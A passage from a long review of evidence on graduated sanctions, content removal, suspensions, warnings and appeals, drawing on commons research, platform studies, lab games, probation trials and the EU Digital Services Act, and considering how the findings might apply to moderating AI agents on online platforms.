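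A community can be more lenient when a single violation does less damage. In one of the villages McKean studied, almost everyone was sneaking into the commons at night during the depression of the 1930s. The inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hard times to pass, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, a single breach of the dikes during a severe drought could have ruined other farmers, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

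The sixth principle is necessary because even simple rules are ambiguous. If every household has to send one person for one day to clean the canals, people can disagree about whether a nine-year-old counts or whether four hours is a day's work. People who miss the day because they are ill also need a way to explain themselves and make up for it. Without one, Ostrom argues, users may come to see the rules as unfair and stop following them.

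### How the principles have fared since

Ostrom derived the principles mainly from commons that had lasted, so they needed testing on a wider set of successes and failures. The best-known test is by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They rated how well 91 later studies supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. They also coded 77 cases by whether each principle was present and whether the community managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked the necessary information, so each principle has its own smaller sample.

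| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent | Cases that fit the principle for each one that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions (fifth) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 2.3 |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution (sixth) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3.2 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them (part of the fourth) | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.7 |

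A case fits a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if it was absent and the community failed. A reasonable share of cases fit the principles on sanctions and disputes, but a far larger share fit the one on accountable monitors. Seven communities had graduated sanctions and still failed.

These comparisons can't show that graduated sanctions caused the successes. Communities that grade their penalties often have good monitors and fair rules as well, and any of these could explain the results. In one study that Cox and colleagues cite, three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one enforced them strictly. This could mean that graduated sanctions work when a community applies them, or only that well-run communities do what their rules require. The condition of a resource can also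 affect how a community polices it. A study of 95 forest systems in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

Baggio and colleagues (2016) studied which combinations of principles went with success in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In all three settings, it mattered that the rules suited local conditions and that people took out in proportion to what they put in. The importance of other principles varied with the resource. These findings make it harder to recommend graduated sanctions to a platform that lacks the other principles.

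Long-lived commons may not have used graduated sanctions much at all. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, coded the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish ones and zero in the English ones. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no sanction, compared with about a fifth of the English rules. De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch commoners needed fewer penalties because they were closely involved in making the rules, whereas in England the manor court was in charge.

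When Dutch commons used graduated sanctions, the penalties could rise steeply. In 1806 the commoners of Raalterwoold set the fine for illegally collecting manure at 2 guilders for the first offence, 6 for the second and 12 for each one after that. In Coevorden, an owner who failed to brand his animals paid a fine the first two times and lost the animals the third time.

The low percentages probably understate how often commoners started with light penalties, because the archives omit informal ones. A detective who accepted a bottle of sake and sent the offender home would have left no record. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every lasting community needs a published ladder of sanctions.

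### After a removal or a warning

Platforms keep much fuller records than any village did, including what each account posted before and after a sanction. Comparing the two periods can overstate the sanction's effect, because people often break rules at the height of an argument and calm down afterwards whatever the moderators do.

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, which studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its moderators remove comments that break the rules, usually with a reason and instructions for appealing, and a third removal within six months brings a ban. The moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. About 40% of the removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime.

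For each of these authors, the researchers compared the last comment before the removal with the first one after it. They then compared that change with the change in a similar author whose own offending comment was still up at that point and was removed slightly later. If authors were just calming down, both groups should have improved. Only the first group broke the rules less often, both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs) and elsewhere in the community (775 pairs). The researchers found no good evidence that removal also reduced swearing or made people more persuasive. Because the method uses only one comment before the removal and one after, it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

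A study of Facebook followed people for longer. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the policy on violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, and above a higher one it deletes them and warns the commenter. A commenter with another recent violation also gets a 24-hour suspension. Comments that score just above and just below the deletion threshold hardly differ, so comparing the people who wrote them is close to running a randomised experiment. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, made this comparison using 412 million comments that US adults posted between June and August 2022. They counted a violation whenever Facebook hid or deleted a later comment, and they excluded the suspension from the follow-up period.

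| Effect of deletion, per author | Violations, 7 days | Violations, 28 days | Posts and comments, 7 days | Posts and comments, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offenders (warning) | −0.12 | −0.19 | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offenders (24-hour suspension) | −0.11 | −0.28 | −3.4 (not significant) | −9.8 (not significant) |

First offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations over the next week, so deletion cut violations by about half. Part of the drop came from reduced posting. People whose comments were deleted posted about a third less that week, and their violations per comment fell by roughly a quarter. After four weeks, the effect on posting volume had mostly faded, but they were still committing fewer violations.

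This is good evidence for the first step of a ladder of sanctions and much weaker evidence for the second. The effect on repeat offenders was similar in size but estimated less precisely, and repeat offenders are different people from first-time offenders, so we can't tell whether suspension added anything to deletion. The study also compared deleting a comment with hiding it. The effect might be larger compared with doing nothing, though hiding had no significant effect of its own at the threshold where Facebook applied it.

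Deletion also changed how other people behaved. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented nearly one later violation per thread, and most of that effect remained after the researchers excluded the person whose comment was deleted. The other participants saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so the deletion can't have deterred them. They probably broke fewer rules because the comment was no longer there to react to.

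Whether a notice explains the rule may also matter. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied removal explanations and users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations tended to post better afterwards, according to the summary in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023). The UF Warrington College of Business describes a similar result among about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities. Removals were associated with fewer later violations, especially when users received an explanation. Neither result shows that the explanations caused the improvement, since moderators may mainly explain removals to people who seem likely to listen.

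### After a suspension

The most detailed evidence on longer suspensions comes from Wikipedia. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil selected 6,026 of 72,332 blocked users. Those selected had been active for at least a month, had posted at least eight comments and had received their first block for disruption such as personal attacks or edit warring. The criteria excluded accounts that existed only to cause trouble. The median block lasted one day.

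Within a week of the first block, 15.4% of these editors had broken the rules again and received another, and within six months 38.5% had. Many others left. Some 30% stopped commenting within six months, and a third of those left during the block itself. (The paper's introduction puts six-month reoffending at 18%, but this doesn't fit its other figures. About 52% of the editors eventually received a second block, half of them within 32 days, so at least 26% must have reoffended in little more than a month.)

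Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to reoffend as those with shorter blocks, and more of them left within a month (30% compared with 24%). Moderators presumably give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a deterrent effect. But editors who leave can't reoffend, so the extra departures should have made longer blocks look more effective than they were.

The editors who were most involved in Wikipedia were less likely to leave during a block, but more likely to reoffend, which counts against the hope that committed members will respond best to a mild penalty. Reoffending was also hard to predict. In pairs where one editor had reoffended within six months and the other had reformed, a model using each editor's length of membership and level of activity identified the reoffender about 61% of the time. Predictions based on the length of the block were no better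 than chance.

### What a recidivism rate leaves out

In February 2023, Meta changed Facebook's penalties so that most people would get warnings and explanations for their first six violations, with restrictions on posting typically starting at the seventh. It reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. This figure does not show whether the warnings worked, because there was no comparison with similar users who had received no strike and might have avoided violations at the same rate.

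As in Castellón, most offenders may appear only once regardless of the response. *Who, Why, and How*, a study of Reddit from 2021 to 2025, covers 11.8 million moderation events and 9.3 million users. If each of those users had at least one event, at least 73% had exactly one.

Departures from the platform also distort the measured reoffending rate. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 400 of which would break the rules again within six months, and the suspension doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The rate is 40% if everyone stays, but if 300 leave before they can reoffend, it depends on how many of them would have done so.

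| Would-be reoffenders among the 300 who leave | Accounts that reoffend | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 700 who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 340 | 34% | 49% |
| 120 | 280 | 28% | 40% |
| 200 | 200 | 20% | 29% |

In the middle row, departures alone cut the measured rate from 40% to 28%. Excluding the departed accounts corrects the rate in that row, but only because they were no better or worse than the rest. The top row may better describe Wikipedia, where the most involved editors tended to stay and reoffend.

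The same problem affects studies of bans on whole communities. After Reddit banned several hate communities in 2015, members who stayed active on the site reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, according to a study that Srinivasan and colleagues cite. The figure leaves out anyone who took their hate speech to another site.

Some people who seem to have left a platform have only changed their names. Srinivasan and colleagues did not try to link accounts, so someone who returned under a new name would count as a departure, and any further violation as a newcomer's first offence. Bans on words can fail in a similar way. In another study they cite, users responded to Instagram's ban on 17 tags that promoted eating disorders by inventing variants, which became more popular than the originals and led to more harmful content.

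Detection can also change after the first offence. Suppose 400 of 1,000 warned accounts break the rules once more and the platform catches one violation in five. Its records show 80 reoffenders, or 8%. If moderators watch warned accounts more closely and catch two in five, the records show 160, or 16%, even though nobody has behaved worse. If offenders instead learn which words trigger the detection software and avoid them, the recorded reoffending rate falls while the violations continue.

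These problems would be worse in a comparison of AI agents with people. An agent on a nightly schedule comes back when its suspension ends unless its operator moves it or turns it off, so it has more opportunities to reoffend than a person who might take offence and leave. It may also post hundreds of times as much as a person. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil dealt with differences in activity by matching each reoffender with a reformed editor who had taken at least as many actions since the block, and a study of agents would need to do something similar.

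### Which effects depend on a human offender

Small fines probably worked in the commons Ostrom studied mainly because people were attached to their community. Villagers needed the same water and pasture every year, so even a small fine came with the disapproval of people they would have to deal with for decades. An operator with a long history in one open-source project might feel a similar attachment, but one who runs the same agent on fifty forums probably wouldn't. Conditional compliance might carry over more easily, because an agent could check how many others follow a rule and act accordingly, although someone would have to train or instruct it to do so.

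The effects of warnings, removals and explanations depend on learning. On ChangeMyView, commenters only had to remember the removal until their next comment, which an agent could do if the notice reached it during the same session. On Facebook the effect lasted at least four weeks, which a stateless agent couldn't match on its own. But if an operator reads the notice and fixes the fault, the improvement may last longer than a warned person's, because the agent won't break the rules again in anger.

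Other effects come only from containment. A Japanese intruder who had lost his tools and horse couldn't keep cutting, and a deleted Facebook comment couldn't provoke a reply. These effects should carry over to AI agents most directly, but they last only as long as the platform can keep the offender out. A banned agent may need only a new account to return under another identity, which a banished villager couldn't do.

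## Controlled experiments with people

Records from villages and platforms can't show how the same offenders would have behaved under a different penalty. Experiments come closer because researchers assign penalties at random. But most experiments test something other than escalation, so their relevance to it depends on exactly what differed between the groups.

### The public goods game

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from one game in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so contributing a token earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

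| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps all 20 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything than by contributing everything. If all four players keep everything, each earns 20 tokens, compared with 32 if they all contribute everything. Human players typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less over the rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did not find this decline when language models played.

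Costly punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Suppose each token spent takes three from the target. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the three can cancel the free-rider's gain of 12 by spending four tokens between them. This leaves the group 16 tokens worse off. If the free-rider then reforms, the group earns 12 more tokens in every later round and recovers its loss within two rounds. Punishment in the last round only lowers the group's earnings, because there are no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

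Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2002 that many people pay to punish free-riders, though a selfish player would leave that to others. They did so even when the groups changed after every round and the punisher couldn't benefit from the offender's later improvement. The punishment raised contributions. But when Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game around the world, people in some places punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, and this sometimes cancelled out the benefit of having punishment. A platform that acts on members' reports could have a similar problem if members report accounts they resent.

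More cooperation also doesn't guarantee that a group ends up better off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the game under 360 conditions with 7,100 online participants. They varied 14 features, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost and force of punishment, and whether players could chat. They ran each version with and without punishment.

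In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. On this scale, a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything and nobody pays for punishment. The group with one free-rider in the example above would score 0.75 before punishing and 0.42 after. A second wave repeated 20 new pairs of conditions 8 to 12 times each. Average efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop was just short of statistical significance. Results varied widely across these 20 settings, with punishment cutting efficiency by 44% in one and raising it by 29% in another.

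The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could communicate. The effects of several features also depended on one another. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much depended on whether players could chat. Statistical models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did, which suggests that even experienced moderators may guess badly about their own platform. Counting only violations could also mislead them. In this experiment, it would have made punishment look successful on average even though players earned less.

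These games still differ from a platform in important ways. Everyone sees what everyone else contributed, so no one escapes detection or is wrongly blamed. The usual version also has no rule requiring heavier punishment for repeat offenders, though players may choose to impose it.

### Who imposes the penalty, and on whom

One way to protect high contributors is to require several people to agree on a punishment. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) compared groups in which one player could punish alone with groups that needed a majority or unanimous vote. Voting stopped individuals from punishing high contributors on their own. But contributions were highest when individuals decided and lowest under unanimity, and groups that had to vote often failed to agree. A platform that required three moderators to approve every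 suspension might likewise prevent some unfair suspensions but let more violations go unpunished.

Most platforms leave punishing rule-breakers to moderators, and laboratory participants seem to like central punishment too. In Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, most people chose to fund a central punisher instead of punishing one another, although the central punisher costs money even when everyone behaves. They made this choice when people who cooperated but wouldn't pay for punishment also faced a penalty.

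People may also accept sanctions before they see any benefit. In a 2006 experiment, players chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, and in the first round they preferred the group without. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, a replication in several laboratories, found no such preference in five of its locations. In the others, players preferred the group with sanctions from the start, even though first-round profits were higher in the group without them.

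Participants were much less accepting of penalties that hit people who had done nothing wrong. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested punishing whole groups for one member's free-riding. The collective penalty was ineffective overall, and more than half of participants called such systems unfair. When players could also punish each other, groups cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Banning every agent that runs on a particular model would be a similar collective penalty, because it would also punish operators whose agents had behaved well.

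### A randomised warning on Twitter

A warning is a message without a penalty, but penalties usually come with a message too, and the message may account for part of their effect. *Punish and Voice*, which includes an experiment with 144 students in Valencia, argues that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal about the norm.

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, tested warnings on Twitter in the summer of 2020. They collected 600,000 tweets that contained words from a list of hateful terms and identified 5,754 authors with recently created accounts, which they expected Twitter to suspend more often than older ones. They saved the names of these accounts' followers. Within two weeks, Twitter had suspended 59 of the accounts. The researchers then looked for followers of the suspended accounts who used a hateful term in at least 3% of their own tweets,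 and so had some reason to think they might be suspended too. They found 4,327 such people, who followed 27 of the suspended accounts.

The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive one of six warnings or none. The warnings were public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers. Engadget's *Personalized warnings could reduce hate speech on Twitter, researchers say* quotes one that named the suspended account, gave hateful language as the suspected reason, and added, "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily." The six warnings formed three pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker version. One pair stressed the consequences of a suspension, another the credibility of the threat, and the third the legitimacy of the warning. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021),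 a more polite message acknowledged that the recipient had "every right" to express themselves and then mentioned suspension.

In the week after a warning, the share of tweets with hateful terms was 0.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The average before the experiment was about 7%, so this was a relative drop of 10%. For someone who tweets eight times a day, that is about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets that week. After a month, Yildirim and colleagues found no effect.

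The message that most strongly stressed legitimacy seemed to work best, with a drop of perhaps 15% to 20%, but the differences between versions were too small to rule out chance. The two messages about what users lose when suspended seemed to work worst, and neither had a statistically significant effect. These results fit poorly with deterrence theory, which would predict a strong response to a reminder of that loss. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language.

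If so, a warning could influence an AI agent that does not fear suspension, as long as the agent reads it at the right time. A stateless agent would lose the benefit when its session ends, so a reminder just before it posts may work better than a notice after a violation. Twitter tested such reminders on people about to send a potentially offensive reply. According to the company, 34% of those who saw one reviewed the reply or decided not to send it.

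The effect of the Twitter warnings faded sooner than that of deletions and warnings on Facebook, where first offenders were still committing fewer violations after four weeks. But Facebook itself notified people after removing their comments, while on Twitter a stranger told people about someone else's punishment. An official warning might have had a larger effect, although Yildirim and colleagues caution that it might also provoke a backlash, which they did not see with their own warnings. They also worry about publicising suspensions that turn out to be mistakes.

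### Swift, certain and mild penalties

The best-known trials of mild penalties come from probation, in which people convicted of a crime stay out of prison as long as they obey certain rules. In ordinary probation, officers often let several violations pass before one sends the offender to prison, sometimes for years. This system of penalties is badly designed because the penalty stays close to zero for several violations and then jumps.

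In 2004, Judge Steven Alm of Hawaii started a programme called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how it works. A judge warns new probationers in open court that every violation will have consequences. Probationers phone a hotline to find out whether they have to take a drug test that day. Anyone who breaks a rule usually gets a hearing within 72 hours and spends a few days in jail, and the sanctions escalate with further violations. The court orders drug treatment only for people who keep failing their tests.

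The first results came from a one-year randomised trial described by Bulman in *Hawaii HOPE*. In the HOPE group, 13% of drug tests were positive, compared with 46% for people on ordinary probation. The HOPE group missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23%, and fewer than half as many were arrested. By January 2015, 28 US states had launched similar programmes.

Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018) report a larger trial in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*. The trial randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. They also summarise a later follow-up of the Hawaii participants.

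| Outcome (HOPE compared with ordinary probation) | Hawaii, 1 year | Hawaii, 76 months | Four-site trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% v 47% | – | 40% v 44% |
| New charge | – | 42% v 47% | – |
| New conviction | – | – | 28% v 26% |
| Probation revoked | 7% v 15% | 13% v 27% | 25% v 22% |

The four-site trial found no overall reduction in recidivism. At two sites, judges revoked probation more often under HOPE. The HOPE group also spent more time in jail (an average of 47 days, compared with 33) and cost more to supervise. In *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), the evaluators doubted that the approach would both improve results and save money across large groups of medium- and high-risk probationers.

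HOPE changed some behaviour. Fewer people in the HOPE group than in the comparison group missed visits to their probation officer (30% compared with 44%) or failed to pay their fees and fines (11% compared with 18%). Separate drug tests by the researchers also found less drug use in the HOPE group. Official records show more drug-related violations in that group (2,107 compared with 915) because its members took far more tests (26,991 compared with 4,942). Judging HOPE by recorded violations alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it made drug use worse. Per hundred tests, the HOPE group had about 8 drug-related violations and the comparison group about 19, although officers sometimes tested people in the comparison group because they already suspected drug use.

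Several factors could plausibly explain the gap between the trials. Hawaii's probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in counselling methods, and Hawken and Kleiman had warned that the programme might not work without such people. Alm later said that HOPE's sanctions were always meant to support a strong rehabilitation programme. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's instructions to the four sites did not mention this, and that at least two sites already based ordinary probation partly on similar principles.

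Poor enforcement is a less convincing explanation, because between 91% and more than 99% of violations led to a sanction, depending on the site. Enforcement was weaker on speed. Only 37% to 66% of violations led to a hearing within three days, though more than three quarters of violators had one within a week.

HOPE might also have looked less effective because ordinary probation was better in the four sites than in Hawaii. Even without HOPE, two of the sites rarely revoked probation, and officers in another could impose short jail stays without a judge. This could explain why revocations did not fall, but it doesn't explain the arrest results, because 44% of the comparison group was arrested again, which left HOPE plenty of room to do better.

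The original effect may also have been short-lived or confined to certain offences. After 76 months, the share of Hawaii participants with a new charge no longer differed significantly between the groups, and drug offences accounted for most of the remaining difference in the number of charges. The first-year figures are for arrests and the later ones are for charges, so they don't show how quickly the effect faded. A randomised trial of a related programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime. A study in Washington State found better results, but the state legalised marijuana during the study period, which may partly explain them.

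Some people weren't afraid of a few days in jail. The evaluators interviewed 21 HOPE probationers, and about a third saw little value in the programme. Some planned to return to crime once their probation ended. Others lost their jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests, so the monitoring itself did some harm. After six months, HOPE probationers rated their officers lower on fairness than the comparison group did (6.3 compared with 7.0 on a nine-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the twelfth month.

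A platform can impose certain and immediate penalties far more easily than a court can, since software can restrict an account seconds after a violation. The probation trials suggest that such penalties would improve compliance with the rules the platform checks most closely. They give less reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere. An operator might fix whatever triggers the automatic penalty without correcting the agent's other faults.

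### Isolating escalation

HOPE's sanctions rose with repeated violations, but the trials can't show whether this mattered, because HOPE also differed from ordinary probation in the frequency of testing, access to treatment, and the speed, certainty and severity of punishment. Hawken and Kleiman found that harsher first sanctions produced no better compliance, which supports a mild first step. Judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths, but their sentences became more similar after they learned that longer terms worked no better.

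Hawken and Kleiman also counted how many people in Hawaii's pilot programme reached each step in their first year.

| Violations in the first year | Share of probationers | Share of these who stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 48% | About a third |
| At least two | 32% | About a third |
| At least three | 22% | About a third |

A steady rate of stopping at each step could mean that harsher sanctions worked no better than milder ones. But the people who reached the third step were probably harder to influence than those who stopped at the first, so the harsher sanctions could also have been more effective, by just enough to offset that difference. A comparison group with flat penalties would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

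van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, made this comparison in the laboratory. They used a common-pool resource game, which resembles a fishery or a shared forest. Players draw on a shared resource, so the temptation is to take too much, whereas in the public goods game it is to give too little. The players sanctioned one another under either a graduated system, in which the penalty depended on the offender's history of violations, or a strict one. The researchers also varied whether they imposed the system or the participants chose it.

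Graduated sanctions supported cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. There was only partial evidence that a system works better when participants choose it than when it is imposed. Ostrom's commons had both graduated sanctions and rules chosen by their users, so her cases could not separate the effects of the two. Operators who accept a forum's rules by ticking a box have had no part in choosing them, but these results suggest that graduated sanctions might still help.

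| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Role of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | Whether players could punish, with severity and other features varied across games | Not tested |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Whether a warning arrived, and its wording | Not tested |
| Hawken and Kleiman; Lattimore and colleagues | Certainty, speed, severity, monitoring and treatment, all together | One part of a package |
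| van Klingeren and Buskens | Graduated or strict sanctions, chosen or imposed | Tested directly |

If a direct comparison favours graduated sanctions over strict ones, the reason might be the rising penalties or just the mild start. Suppose a strict system takes 6 tokens for every offence, while a graduated one takes 2, then 6, then 10. Someone who offends three times loses 18 tokens under either system, but someone who offends once loses 6 under the strict system and only 2 under the graduated one. Adding a third group with a flat penalty of 2 tokens would help separate the two explanations. If the graduated system did better than both flat ones, a mild start alone could not explain the result.

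A platform could run this trial on AI agents by randomly assigning offenders to the three schedules. It would have to put all of an operator's agents on the same schedule, because an operator warned about one agent may fix the others too. If those others were on different schedules, the difference between the schedules would shrink. The platform would also need to check all three groups equally often and link new accounts to the operators who opened them, since uneven checks and unlinked accounts both distort recidivism rates.

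## Appeals: effects on error, perceived fairness and later conduct

The experiments on penalties mostly assumed that the punished party was guilty. Real platforms sometimes sanction accounts that broke no rule, and an appeal is the usual remedy. Appeals can also reveal faulty rules or detectors, and they may make people who lose their appeals more willing to accept the platform's authority. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for content moderation professionals, lists similar benefits: appeals correct errors, give users a voice and show how well users understand the policies.

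Ines's appeal could have any of these effects. If the moderator restores her account because nineteen of the reports described a different fault, he corrects one case. If he also notices that the forum treats any reports with the same error message as duplicates, he can fix the check for everyone, including people who never appealed. If he rejects the appeal but explains why, she may accept the decision and keep using the forum.

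A platform can correct individual mistakes, prevent similar ones or make users feel fairly treated without doing the other two. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required people to use their real names. Restoring his account would not have helped the next person whose real name looked invented. User satisfaction is also poor evidence that appeals catch mistakes, because some users might find a courteous process fair even if it almost never reversed a decision.

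A platform can find a faulty rule without an appeal. In February 2026, Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders and whose name included a racial slur. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer made the decision and the user never appealed. Meta itself referred the case to the Board because it has difficulty judging from a profile alone whether someone intends to break the rules.

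### Feeling fairly treated

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from what it decides. Researchers usually divide it into four parts. Voice is the chance to give your side. Neutrality means explaining the rules and applying them consistently and without bias. Respect is courteous treatment, and trustworthy motives are a sincere concern for the people affected. Studies of courts and police suggest that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily, and follow the rules more willingly afterwards, if they think the procedure was fair.

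In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect online. With Twitter's help, they offered a survey to people who had recently broken its rules against hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. Twitter had made these people delete the offending tweet before they could use the site again. Of the 186,405 accounts that saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey. Twitter's records showed that 22% of respondents broke the rules again in the next 90 days.

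People who thought the process was fair were only slightly less likely to reoffend. The coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in a diagram. If these are standardised coefficients, as is usual for this kind of model, someone whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average was about 2 or 3 percentage points less likely to reoffend. Past violations were a better predictor (0.13), and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending.

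The survey also asked about separate parts of the experience.

| Statement about Twitter's process | Correlation with overall fairness | Correlation with reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| It treated me with respect | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| I understand why I had to remove the tweet | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| It considers my feedback about the rules | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| It considered my point of view | 0.55 | −0.04 |
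| It clearly explained why | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| It treats everyone the same | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| It gave me an opportunity to give my point of view | 0.42 | −0.03 |

The opportunity to speak, which an appeal form most obviously provides, has the weakest link with both perceived fairness and reoffending. Being considered is linked somewhat more strongly, and understanding the decision more strongly still. This fits the reasons people gave for breaking the rules. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. Even after Twitter had notified them of a violation, a quarter either thought it had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure.

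These correlations can't show that fair treatment caused anyone to behave better. Some people may be more inclined to accept rules, so they rate the process as fair and break fewer rules. In the same survey, people who cared more about free speech reoffended more and those who cared more about safety reoffended less. These links were about as strong as the link between fairness and reoffending.

Detection errors could also produce the correlation. People whose tweets Twitter had wrongly flagged would have good reason to call the process unfair. If they kept tweeting in the same way, Twitter might wrongly flag them again, and the researchers would count a reoffence. Feeling unfairly treated would then predict recorded reoffending even if it had no effect on anyone's conduct.

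The sample is also a weakness, because more than 94% of those who saw the invitation ignored it. People who had left Twitter or had already been banned could not answer.

Katsaros and colleagues accept that their survey shows only associations. They cite a 2021 study by Tyler and others as one that could support causal conclusions. In that study, users who received education about a platform's rules in the week after a removal had fewer posts removed later. This is better evidence, but it concerns explaining the rules, which a platform can do without offering appeals.

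### Testing appeals against no appeal

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment comparing several ways to appeal an automated moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to the use of automation, the platform's inconsistency and the whole aim of moderating content. An appeal reviewer can do very little about most of these objections.

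This result and the Twitter survey both suggest that a place to complain is worth little by itself, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The survey links fairness mostly to the reply, meaning whether people understood the decision and felt that someone had considered their view. The experiment measured perceptions and not later conduct, so an appeal might still reduce reoffending, for instance by making the rule clearer.

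A bad appeals process may also do some harm. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) studied people whom Instagram and TikTok had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found serious loopholes in the automated appeals they used to try to recover their accounts. People may well trust a platform less if it seems to ignore their appeals than if it offers no appeals at all.

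The case for appeals therefore rests mainly on correcting errors. The evidence that they improve later conduct is thin.

### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal whether or not appealing improves their behaviour. Suppose Ines lives in the EU and the forum is a large commercial platform.

The process begins with Article 17. The official text from the Council of the European Union requires a platform to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, cuts off payments, or suspends or closes an account. The statement is due by the day the restriction starts, regardless of how the platform reached its decision. The platform owes no statement if it doesn't have the user's electronic contact details, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The operator of a spam bot would therefore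 get no statement, but Ines would, because her duplicates, though high-volume, were neither deceptive nor commercial.

Ines could then complain to the platform under Article 20, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. The platform has to reverse its decision if the complaint gives it good enough reason to think that the content was allowed, or if it indicates that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Ines made the first argument about the nineteen distinct reports and the second about the broken search page.

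Article 20 also requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This is weaker than a right to have a person read the complaint, because a platform might comply by having one employee supervise software that processes thousands of complaints a day.

If a platform rejects a user's complaint, Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the user go to an independent dispute body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine certified bodies in eight member states. The service is generally free for users because the platforms pay for it. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding.

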